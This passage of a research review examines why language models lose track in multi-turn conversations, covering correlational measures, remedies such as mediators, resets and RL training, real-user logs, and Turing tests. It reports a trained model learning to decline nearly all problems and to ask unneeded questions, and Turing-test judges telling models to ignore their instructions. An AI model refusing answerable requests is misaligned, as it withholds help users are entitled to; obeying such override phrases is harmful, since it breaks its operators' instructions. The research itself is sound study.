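Failed conversations had a lower average κ than successful ones in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.03 to 0.15. Their states also spread out less, although for the airline tasks this difference could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues interpret this to mean that failing models reverse direction and settle too early on a narrow set of possibilities. But these results are correlations, and a harder task might cause both the reversals and the failure.

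Failed conversations were also longer, which affects both measures. The researchers addressed this by taking one state per turn, but an average over a whole conversation still includes late turns that shorter conversations never reach. κ also requires three states, so it cannot be computed for a conversation with only two user messages.

They next used the measures to decide when a model should reason before acting in the customer-service tasks. The success rate rose from 24.1% with no reasoning to 39.6%. The new method always reasoned on the first two turns, before its measures became available, so a fairer comparison is with a model that reasoned only on those turns. That model succeeded about 35% of the time. The 39.6% also comes from picking whichever of the two measures worked better in each setting.

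It is doubtful that the method works by detecting failure. The hidden states spread out more in successful conversations, but according to the paper's description, the second measure triggered extra reasoning when the spread was growing quickly. Using this measure still beat reasoning on only the first two turns in all four settings. In any case, adding reasoning doesn't test whether the path of the hidden states causes failure, which would require changing the states themselves.

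Li and colleagues changed hidden states in Qwen3-14B. They first compared the states after helpful single-reply edits with those after edits that made no difference. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed the later states slightly more than the others did. When they pooled all the conversations, the difference reversed, because the two kinds of edit came from different mixtures of tasks. Even the within-conversation result is only a correlation, and it is unsurprising, since an edit that changes the answer has to change something inside the model.

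They then ran the edited conversation but replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding state from the original. If the model returned to its bad answer, that state must have carried at least part of the harm. For table captions, they did this layer by layer in two separate groups of conversations. The two groups' results were moderately similar across layers, with a correlation of 0.46, but in the second group, the effects in the layers they had chosen in advance could have been due to chance.

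No other measurement worked across tasks. Blocking the model's attention to the edited reply had a clear effect for commands to other software, but not for programs. The amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish replies worth replacing from those that made no difference, so a model may attend strongly to an earlier reply without being misled by it.

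## Attempts to fix the problem and what they reveal about its causes

An experimenter can replace old replies after a conversation ends, but a remedy has to work during the conversation. Its results are also evidence about the cause of the problem, because a remedy for the wrong cause should help little. However, most remedies change several things at once, so their results rarely identify a single cause.

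### Reminders, hints and lower temperature

If models fail because they overlook facts from earlier messages, repeating those facts should help. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of repetition on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In one, each new user message also repeated all the earlier ones. In the other, the conversation ran as usual, and then a final message told the model that its solutions had been wrong, listed all the facts and asked it to try again.

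| How the task arrived | GPT-4o | Share of loss recovered | GPT-4o-mini | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pieces | 59.1 | – | 50.4 | – |
| In pieces, repeating all earlier user messages each turn | 65.3 | 18% | 61.8 | 31% |
| In pieces, with a final recap | 76.6 | 52% | 66.5 | 44% |
| As a list in one message | 90.9 | 94% | 84.4 | 93% |
| As the original instruction | 93.0 | 100% | 86.8 | 100% |

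GPT-4o lost 33.9 points when the task came in pieces. Constant repetition recovered 6.2 of them and the recap 17.5.

The recap is impractical because a chatbot can't know which message will be the user's last, but it is the more informative experiment. It contains the same facts as the single-message list and leaves no doubt about whether the user has accepted the earlier answers, so the main difference is the failed conversation before it. Only the failed conversations needed a recap, and roughly 43% of them (17.5 of 40.9) succeeded after one. Those failures probably involve harder problems than average, so a fresh list would not have solved 91% of them either. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the old replies continued to hurt performance.

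Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's standing instructions, warning that the user might leave things out and telling the model it could ask about them. The average score rose by only 1.1 points, with a gain of 6.7 on code and a loss of 6.0 on commands to other software. *Found in Conversation* tried stronger measures on small models, including a rule against answering too soon and a judge that blocked premature answers. These helped little or made things worse. Guessing could still be a cause of failure, but a warning is evidently not enough to prevent it.

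Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received full instructions. When the instructions came in pieces, unreliability was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. In practice, models are not perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change what the user says next and everything the model reads afterwards. Such a difference has little chance to grow when the model replies only once.

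### Giving the model one clean request

Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation so far and writes out what the user wants as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. In the example of Josh's house, the mediator would write a request for the profit that includes the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value, but leaves out the agent's fee that the assistant had invented.

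The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model wrote by comparing conversations in which the assistant failed with full instructions that it had followed successfully for the same tasks. One set required the mediator to collect facts only from the user, ignore the assistant's replies and put the question last.

GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5 to 72.6, GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8 to 81.9. Each model recovered about 57% to 62% of what it had lost. Other ways of handling the conversation history helped GPT-4o-mini much less. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts and retrieves them later, raised its average to 56.5, and summaries raised it to 54.7. With summaries, its database score fell from 52.5 to 44.9.

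The mediator's success confirms that much of the needed information was already in the transcript. Liu and colleagues conclude that remembering facts is different from understanding what the user wants done with them. But ignoring the assistant's replies also removes the model's own mistakes from its input, which would help even if the model had understood the user perfectly.

In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 when given a plain list of the user's facts, about ten points more than with the mediator. Its scores on full instructions were almost identical in the two studies. The comparison slightly favors the list, because Laban and colleagues had checked its wording, whereas a live conversation contains messages such as "yes" that make sense only after a question. Even so, the mediator's advantage over summaries may come more from dropping the old replies without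 losing too many facts than from insight into the user.

The rules also came from the same benchmark as the test. Liu and colleagues took five examples per task and removed them from the test set. But the remaining conversations had the same kind of simulated user, who rarely objects to a reply, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would work for other kinds of users.

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, rewrote the request only when the model seemed to be getting confused. Their signal was entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads its bets. If Pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i of a reply with n tokens, the average entropy is

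H̄ = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_v Pᵢ(v) log Pᵢ(v).

When H̄ rises by more than a set threshold from one reply to the next, the system has the model rewrite all the user's messages as one request. A fresh copy of the model, with no history, answers it, and the conversation continues from there. The threshold was 0.3 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. (An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69.)

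Across five tasks, GPT-4o scored 75.6 with resets, compared with 51.4 in ordinary piecemeal conversations and 79.2 when all the pieces were listed in one message. Resets would therefore have recovered 87% of the loss, but they can hardly explain all of that gain. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 pieces, and a question had about six pieces, so roughly one question in eight or nine involved a reset. Even if every reset had turned a failure into a success, the score would have risen by only about 12 points, not the reported 24. Some tasks could have had many more resets than the average. A likelier reason is that Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from Laban and colleagues instead of running those conversations again.

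The comparison of different triggers is more reliable. With Llama-3.1-8B on database queries, resetting every five pieces raised accuracy by 26 points and resetting on entropy raised it by 40, but the entropy trigger also caused more than twice as many resets. On commands, the entropy trigger used fewer resets than the fixed schedule and gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5. With 50 questions, that difference is too small to settle whether timing matters. Resetting on a fixed schedule helped considerably by itself, as expected if the old conversation was causing the problem.

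### Rewarding models for waiting

The explanation that blames training for the next reply makes a more direct prediction: a reward for how the whole conversation turns out should change what a model does early on. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. For each candidate reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reward was the average value of

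R = S − min(λN, 1) + E

over several such continuations. S is success at the task, N is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for length, and E is a model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Training then made replies with higher rewards more likely.

In one example, the user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also removed common words such as "the", which the user had not asked for. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked which method the user preferred and how to handle errors, then wrote a correct program. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the original model's first reply. A score based on immediate success gave both first replies zero, since one program was wrong and the other reply contained no program. Scoring the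 replies by looking two turns ahead strongly favoured the question.

The average gains were modest. The share of programs that passed their tests was 9.3% for the original model, 11.0% when its instructions encouraged it to ask questions, and 13.0% after training. On hard mathematics problems, the figures were 11.0%, 12.5% and 16.5%, so the trained model solved eight more problems out of 200 than the model with the added instructions. The judge's rating of engagement in document editing doubled, from 46 to 92, but the training reward included a rating of that kind, so the increase mainly shows that the model learned what it was trained to do.

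In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explicitly rewarded the model for waiting. In most practice conversations, the model received every piece of a problem and earned a reward for a correct final answer. In a tenth of the conversations, the researchers withheld some pieces and rewarded the model only for declining to answer. Training began with complete problems, moved on to problems split into two pieces, and added another piece each time the average reward reached 80% of its starting level.

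When instructions came in pieces, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its single-message score before this training and 75.1% after it. It also declined to answer 73.4% of the problems it couldn't yet solve, up from 33.5%. Training it to imitate answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised that rate to 49.0% but left the share of its score it kept at 62.7%. Gemini also gets lost in conversation, and imitating it was evidently not enough to improve that share.

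The researchers then varied the proportion of unsolvable conversations with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Unsolvable practice conversations | Share of single-message score kept | Unsolvable problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

These results are closer to an experiment on waiting than the correlation between late answers and success was, because the researchers set the incentive themselves. Rewarding only correct answers helped a little, and adding some reward for holding back helped more. When that reward was too large, the model learned to decline nearly everything, which is easier than solving the problem.

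### Teaching models to recover

A model that waits for all the facts must still combine them. *Found in Conversation* separates these two skills better than the other studies. The researchers first trained models on arithmetic conversations in which the assistant puts off answering, asks for a missing fact where it can, and gives a correct answer at the end. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 44.7 to 55.6, compared with 71.5 when the same facts were listed in one message. Training on the final answers may account for some of that gain. After training, the model also tended to put off answering too often.

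In the second stage, the model learns from itself. A "teacher" copy sees the facts as a list in one message, while the "student" works through the conversation and writes its own replies along the way. For every token of the final answer, training compares the probabilities p that the teacher gives to each possible next token with the student's probabilities q. The measure of disagreement is

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q),

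where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. D is zero when teacher and student agree exactly, and training pushes it down.

This method brought Llama-3.1-8B to 71.7, level with its score on the list. The score reached only 60.0 when the replies in the middle of the conversation came from a fixed collection instead of from the model itself, so practice at answering after its own replies added nearly 12 points. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss on arithmetic.

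*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also used a model as its own teacher, but trained the middle replies as well as the last one. For each middle reply, the teacher's input was the user's messages without the assistant's earlier replies. For the last reply, it was the user's messages and the full original instruction. With *MAIGO*, Qwen2.5-7B's average on four tasks with instructions given in pieces rose from 52.8 to 66.1, while its average on full instructions slipped from 79.3 to 78.6. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reached 55.2 on the instructions in pieces after the same number of training steps.

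Without the training on middle replies, the model scored 61.6, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the rest of the method, mainly from learning to answer well at the end. On commands to other software, most of the improvement appeared only after the model had received the last piece of the instructions, so luckier early guesses can't be the main reason for it. The model still scored only 46.8 on those commands, compared with 82.1 with full instructions. In a separate test, deleting the untrained model's earlier replies gave a score of 54.5, so this simpler remedy may work better on that task.

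These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models' architecture causes the problem. The training changed no layers and left the facts in the same order, yet small models recovered most of the performance they had lost on arithmetic. The results also contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone can't close the gap, at least in conversations where the user eventually supplies every fact.

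Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a compact running memory instead of rereading a growing history. Models trained this way did better than models trained on full histories, even when both had the full history at test time. Practice at deciding what to keep therefore seems to have changed how the models used a conversation, since the benefit did not come only from having less to read.

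### What the remedies cost, and where they carry over

A mediator needs an extra run of a model to write the request, and each of ERGO's resets needs two, one to rewrite the messages and one to answer. The more serious problem is that ERGO keeps only the user's messages, so a user who writes "sharpen sentence 2" after a reset may be referring to a sentence the model can no longer see. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can discard context that an open-ended conversation needs. Tests that never require the model's earlier replies don't detect this problem.

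Training avoids those drawbacks but can change how a model behaves when a request has no missing information. Wu and colleagues tested their programming assistant on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But on clear questions it failed to answer directly 27.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. If an unneeded question is as bad as a missed one, the trained model does better only when at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

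The smallest model in *Found in Conversation*, Llama-3.2-3B, became worse at using facts listed in one message. Its score fell from 60.2 to 52.6, while the larger models kept most of their single-message ability. Conversations also became up to a third shorter, because the models asked brief questions instead of making long guesses.

The gains from training carry over better to some tasks than to others. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics and programming, and its score on database queries given in pieces rose from 46.1 to 63.2. Its score on commands to other software rose only from 48.5 to 52.3, though it scored 97.4 when given everything at once. *Found in Conversation* reports large gains on both of those tasks, but only after further training on 45 to 201 examples of each, which also taught the required answer format. After that training, Phi-4 scored 89.0 on commands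 given in pieces, well above the 67.3 it had originally scored when given a list, so some of its gain did not come from handling conversation better.

All of these tests use a cooperative simulated user. In a preliminary check, *Found in Conversation* had the user state false values and correct them later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as it did with a user who made no mistakes. This is encouraging, but the user making the corrections was still simulated.

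Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and spent 10.4% less time. People whose assistant had only been told to ask questions took longer than either group, and one complained that it kept asking the same ones. The documents had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the trained model lost track less often. But one of its users said they had to repeat information they had already given.

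## Evidence from real users and live human tests

In most of the experiments so far, a script or a program played the user. Real users choose their own tasks, leave when they like, and write differently once they learn what a chatbot handles badly. Their conversations show how often the situations in those experiments arise, but the cause of a failure is harder to identify.

### How long real conversations are

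Two large public collections date from ChatGPT's first years. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains just over a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a free website where visitors could also compare two models side by side.

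WildChat conversations average 2.5 user messages, and LMSYS conversations average 2.0. About 59% of WildChat conversations contain only one user message, and 3.7% contain more than ten. The WildChat conversations that continue past the first reply average 4.7 user messages, so about 60% of user messages in the dataset are follow-ups. A test with two user messages is therefore nearly as long as the average chat, but less than half as long as the average multi-turn chat.

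These averages may be too low for regular users. Some people visited the LMSYS site to try out models, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the near-identical messages they found. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of users in a later, larger version of WildChat had only one conversation. That study used people's own ChatGPT histories, obtained under the EU's data-protection law. The conversations in them averaged about six turns, nearly twice the figure for WildChat. People who share their histories may be unusually keen users, so the true average could lie between the two.

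### What a short conversation means

*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined about 88,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. Of these, 27.7% ended after one reply, which the study takes to mean that ChatGPT had answered the question successfully. That may often be true of ShareGPT, since people probably share chats they are pleased with. In a log that isn't limited to shared chats, a user who leaves after one reply may just as well have given up.

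In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat users who had more than one session. In 10.7% of sessions, the user began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. Each restart splits one troublesome task into two conversations, both of which may look short and successful.

Huang and colleagues also found WildChat users who abandoned a conversation for a new one, and they quote online advice that you "only can get 3–5 responses before you need to start over". If many people follow such advice, logs will contain fewer long failed conversations than if everyone kept going.

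Long conversations are also hard to interpret. Some ShareGPT conversations have more than 700 messages, probably because the user never opened a new chat when the subject changed. Huang and colleagues read 50 conversations and found three common patterns: questions about a text supplied at the start, loosely related questions that could stand alone, and repeated feedback on one piece of work. Only the last pattern resembles the experiments in which a model has to keep revising its answer. In a separate analysis of 150 WildChat conversations, about 40% of the later user messages did not refer to anything before the previous exchange.

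Conversations also last longer when users comment on the replies. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found that LMSYS conversations containing feedback had an average of 5.5 user messages. Dissatisfied users may keep a conversation going, but users also have more chances to comment in a longer conversation, and a conversation with only one user message can't contain any feedback. On average, the feedback came at about the third user message, so a test that stops after two would miss much of it.

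### Who asks and who corrects

Shaikh and colleagues used logs to study grounding between users and assistants. They compared WildChat and conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, the collection of booking dialogues, in which a person plays the assistant. Their labels distinguish several things a message can do:

- A clarification resolves an ambiguity, as in "Do you want a story or a plan for one?"
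- A follow-up builds on the last message, as in "Can you make it longer?"
- A repair is a correction like Ines's "No, I meant six people".
- A reformulation puts the same request in other words.

To check the labels assigned by GPT-4o-mini, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages from 30 conversations by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, but after discussion their agreement reached 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 score against their final labels was 0.75. It scored 0.67 for clarifications, but the sample contained only seven of them, so small differences in clarification rates deserve little weight.

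The paper's main result is that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. The humans in this comparison were the users in the same chats, and 6% of their messages were clarifications, compared with 2% of the models' messages. The result therefore doesn't show that a person in the model's place would have asked more often. In MultiWOZ, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their messages, although they may have had less reason to ask, because booking a hotel is more predictable than most of what people ask a chatbot.

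Models and human assistants differ more clearly in how often they follow up. Users sent 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but in MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, users sent only 1.7 times as many. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. This fits the simulated conversations, in which models answered early and at length.

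Users did much of the work of putting things right. Repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of their messages to chatbots and 7% of their messages to human assistants. (The paper gives 18% for repairs and 5% for reformulations, but it also describes the 10.7% rate of restarts as higher than the rate of repair, so it may have swapped the two.)

In WildChat, the chance that a user's message was a repair or a reformulation was 12% at the start and 30% just after another such message. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but some requests may just be harder, as with the patients' questions. If users objected to 41% of replies in a fifth of conversations and to 5% in the rest, and no objection affected the next, the chance of an objection would be 12% overall and 29% just after another one, close to the WildChat figures.

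The researchers also trained a small model to predict from the request alone what the user would do in their next message, to see whether trouble could be forecast before any reply. Its average score was 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some requests are evidently more likely to go wrong whatever the reply, but the request alone is a weak predictor.

They then used such forecasts to choose 1,740 WildChat requests for a test called RIFTS. In about three-quarters of them, the model is supposed to ask a clarifying question or offer a follow-up. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only about 2% of the time. Their overall scores averaged 23%, while a model that never asked anything would score about 24%.

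The low scores confirm that these models, which are now old, almost always answered straight away, but that wasn't necessarily wrong every time. A model does need to ask a question before it can reply usefully to "I need to remove a heart". But RIFTS also requires a question after "What causes tailbone pain?", where a list of common causes would help most people.

### What logs can't separate

Models behave similarly in the logs and the simulations, but logs can't measure how much accuracy models lose in conversation. That would require the same user to make the same request in a single message, and the request would need a known right answer. Comparing first replies with fifth replies doesn't isolate the loss, because most users with easy requests have left by the fifth, so the remaining requests may be harder and the remaining users more patient.

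Users also adapt to the models they use. Someone who has learned that a chatbot guesses when details are missing may put every detail in one long message, and the conversation will look like an easy success. Another may break a task into small steps that the model can do separately. If most people did this, models could get lost as easily as they do in the simulations, and the logs would not show it. If a model improved, its users might make vaguer requests, so the rate of repairs might not fall.

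### Benchmark questions in people's own words

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, came closer to a matched comparison by giving people questions with known answers. They took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, earning ten cents for each correct answer.

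Workers had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked. Half had to try each question themselves before using the chatbot, and the others could use it immediately. To measure the models alone, the researchers gave them each full question, with all the answer options, 50 times and let them reply freely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the models alone and for the workers who could use the chatbot immediately.

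| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

Without a human user, GPT-4o beat Llama by about 25 points on average, but people with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by only nine. When people tried the question first, the difference fell to five. People lost much of GPT-4o's advantage on mathematics and physics, and they made up for some of Llama's mistakes. On the moral questions, for instance, people without a chatbot scored between 73% and 79%, so they had good reason to overrule Llama.

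The models' scores were also a poor predictor of which questions people would get right. The correlation was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if people had answered each question as accurately as the model.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, where the user asked a nearly exact version of the question, the model answered and the user submitted that answer. At least that share of users must have asked the full question, since some who did would have received no clear answer or rejected the one they got.

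Chang and colleagues investigated why users submitted wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times on its own. This happened in more than 300 conversations. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of these failed conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69%, the user's first substantive message was not a near-exact version of the question, and was often a related question that left out something essential.

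This supports the idea that incomplete requests cause errors with real people. But these failures differ from getting lost, because some users, unlike the simulated ones, never supplied the missing facts. In the 36% of cases where GPT-4o gave the right answer, the person rejected it, overlooked it or chose the wrong option.

The setup may also have made incomplete questions more common. The researchers disabled copying and pasting because people usually have their own questions in their heads, not on the screen. But the workers were retyping someone else's question, which gave them a reason to shorten it. The single-message scores show what would have happened if they had pasted the whole question.

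Conversation sometimes helped. The researchers also looked at cases where a person using a model correctly answered a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the person the right answer. In about a tenth, it had started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one during the conversation. Some of the people whose model never gave the right answer will have guessed correctly, since each question had four options. Among people who answered before using the model, 54% of wrong answers became right afterwards, and 10% of right answers became wrong.

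Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the user. It greatly overestimated how accurate people would be because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. Training it on the real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy from about 0.4 to between 0.63 and 0.65 on questions it had not seen. A simulator without this training can therefore make a model look more useful than it is, even when the task is only to pass on a question.

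### Judging conversations without an answer key

Most conversations have no set of correct answers to score against, so researchers often ask people to judge them. If Ines rated her conversation with Paul four out of five, the score would not show that Paul took "six" to mean the hour, or that he later kept his promise about the deposit.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) proposed a more detailed method, ABC-Eval, in which people mark specific faults in each reply. The study found that the chatbots of the time often gave replies that were irrelevant, inconsistent, lacking in common sense or poor at responding to emotion. Their weaknesses could be quite different from one chatbot to another. The study also argued that overall ratings and side-by-side comparisons may be unsuitable for identifying these weaknesses, although an overall rating may be the cheapest reliable way to measure general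 quality.

Chatbots have changed so much since then that the error rates are only of historical interest. Marking individual replies is still useful because it shows where a conversation went wrong and whether the speaker repaired the mistake.

### Five-minute Turing tests

In a Turing test, people also judge a conversation they take part in, but they decide who is human rather than how good the replies are. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge said which one was human. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who each acted as judge in four games and as the human in four others. The final data covered 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each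 side.

The researchers told every language model that it was taking part in a Turing test and instructed it to convince the judge it was human. They also gave some models a persona prompt with instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise a weak imitation.

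The table shows how often judges chose the AI system as the human. If they couldn't tell the difference, the figure should be about 50%. The last column comes from a later version of the test with a 15-minute limit.

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
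| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

In the five-minute tests first reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was given a persona and 36% of the time when it wasn't. The model was the same in both cases, and instructions to be shy and use slang are unlikely to have made it much better at following a conversation, so the test depends heavily on conversational style.

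The judges made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the other party's job or day, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the other party was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Most questions like these can be answered one at a time, without revising anything said before. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, but few did.

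In 23% of games, judges gave reasons that concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who "kept avoiding questions". Verdicts based on how directly a witness handled questions were among the most accurate. Judging this way tests coherence, but mostly between one message and the next. More judges (27%) mentioned style, including typing errors. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

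### Longer and later versions

More time could give judges a better chance to catch a model that loses track of the conversation. In the five-minute version, judges did better against LLaMa in longer games, though length had no clear effect across all the systems combined. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the 15-minute version with 205 online workers and did not let them stop early. A typical conversation in these games had 22 messages.

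Judges still couldn't reliably pick the human over either language model. They chose LLaMa as the human in 56% of games, down from 65% among online workers, but with about 150 games in each group, this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so its 76% can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 59%. Judges got no better as the number of messages increased.

Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found the opposite with GPT-4. Only one participant mistook the model for a human, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. They suggest that models may have passed elsewhere because of short time limits. Given the 15-minute results, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4 was also an older model, and Jones and Bergen note that participants in earlier three-party tests had identified older models as machines more than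 90% of the time.

People can do slightly better than guessing in even less time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. According to the paper, Turing's figure of five minutes came from his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion for passing.

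Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges mistook AI systems speaking English for humans between 0% and 38% of the time, and judged real speakers to be human 87% of the time. Dialogue length did not significantly affect the judges' accuracy. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so judges may have identified them by an unnatural voice before noticing any failure to follow the conversation.

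## What short dialogues can and cannot show

Many judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a person after a few minutes of chat, while GPT-4o often failed tasks given over only two messages. Both results can be right because they concern different abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, uses the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports claims about the ability being tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly report scores as if they were the abilities themselves. This is risky with conversation because short dialogues can't show many of the problems that can arise in longer ones.

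### Failures prove more than successes

If a model solves problems when it gets all the facts in one message but repeatedly fails when the same facts are split across two, it can't reliably follow a conversation, because doing so includes following short ones. A full context window can't explain the failures, since the whole exchange takes up only a few hundred tokens.

A success proves much less. In a two-turn conversation, a model can recover from a mistake only in its second reply, and only if it made one in its first. Two turns are also too few for slow drift to appear. A promise made in the first reply can matter only in the second, whereas Paul's promise about the deposit mattered four messages later, after a misunderstanding and a change of subject.

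A perfect score on short dialogues does not rule out frequent failures in longer ones. If a model makes no mistakes in the 80 two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7% per conversation, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if every further pair of turns carried the same risk and the model never recovered from a mistake, it would go wrong in about 31% of 20-turn conversations.

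The experiments with split instructions were stress tests, so a model's failures in them don't show that it can't follow an ordinary conversation, or how often it would fail in one.

### Slips and recoveries

A simple calculation shows how much a short test can hide. Suppose a chatbot is either on track or off track after each reply. When it is on track, it slips in its next reply with probability e. When it is off track, it recovers with probability r. If aₙ is the chance that it is on track after n replies, then

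aₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)aₙ + r(1 − aₙ).

For a chatbot that starts on track (a₀ = 1), this gives

aₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))(1 − e − r)ⁿ.

The first term is the level at which the chatbot eventually settles, and the second normally shrinks as the conversation goes on. The table compares two chatbots that both slip 5% of the time, one that never recovers and one that recovers half the time. The last column gives the number of conversations per chatbot needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided).

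| Replies | On track, no recovery | On track, 50% recovery | Conversations needed per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 92.8% | about 1,950 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 91.3% | about 190 |
| 8 | 66.3% | 90.9% | about 40 |

Suppose two chatbots each have a 5% chance of going off track at any reply. One never recovers, and the other has a 50% chance of recovering at each later reply. After two replies, they differ only if the first reply goes off track and the second recovers, which happens in 2.5% of conversations (0.05 × 0.5). After eight replies, the chatbot that never recovers is off track in about 34% of its conversations, compared with about 9% for the other.

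These numbers assume that researchers grade only the last reply. If they grade both replies, they can look just at the conversations in which the first one was wrong. About a dozen of those per chatbot would distinguish 50% recovery from none, and at a 5% slip rate, collecting them would take roughly 240 conversations. Planting a mistake in every conversation would cut that number to about a dozen, although a chatbot may recover from a planted mistake more or less easily than from its own. A two-turn test can therefore measure recovery if researchers design it to, but it can't show whether the recovery lasts.

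### How realistic the assumptions are

The calculation assumes that e and r stay the same within and across conversations, that only the chatbot's current state matters, and that the grader makes no errors.

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) fitted the same equation to real answers. They asked multiple-choice questions and then repeated a challenge such as "Think again" or "You are wrong" nine times. They estimated the two probabilities from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. For mathematics questions followed by "Think again", the predicted accuracy of the tenth answer was within 0.4 points of the actual accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

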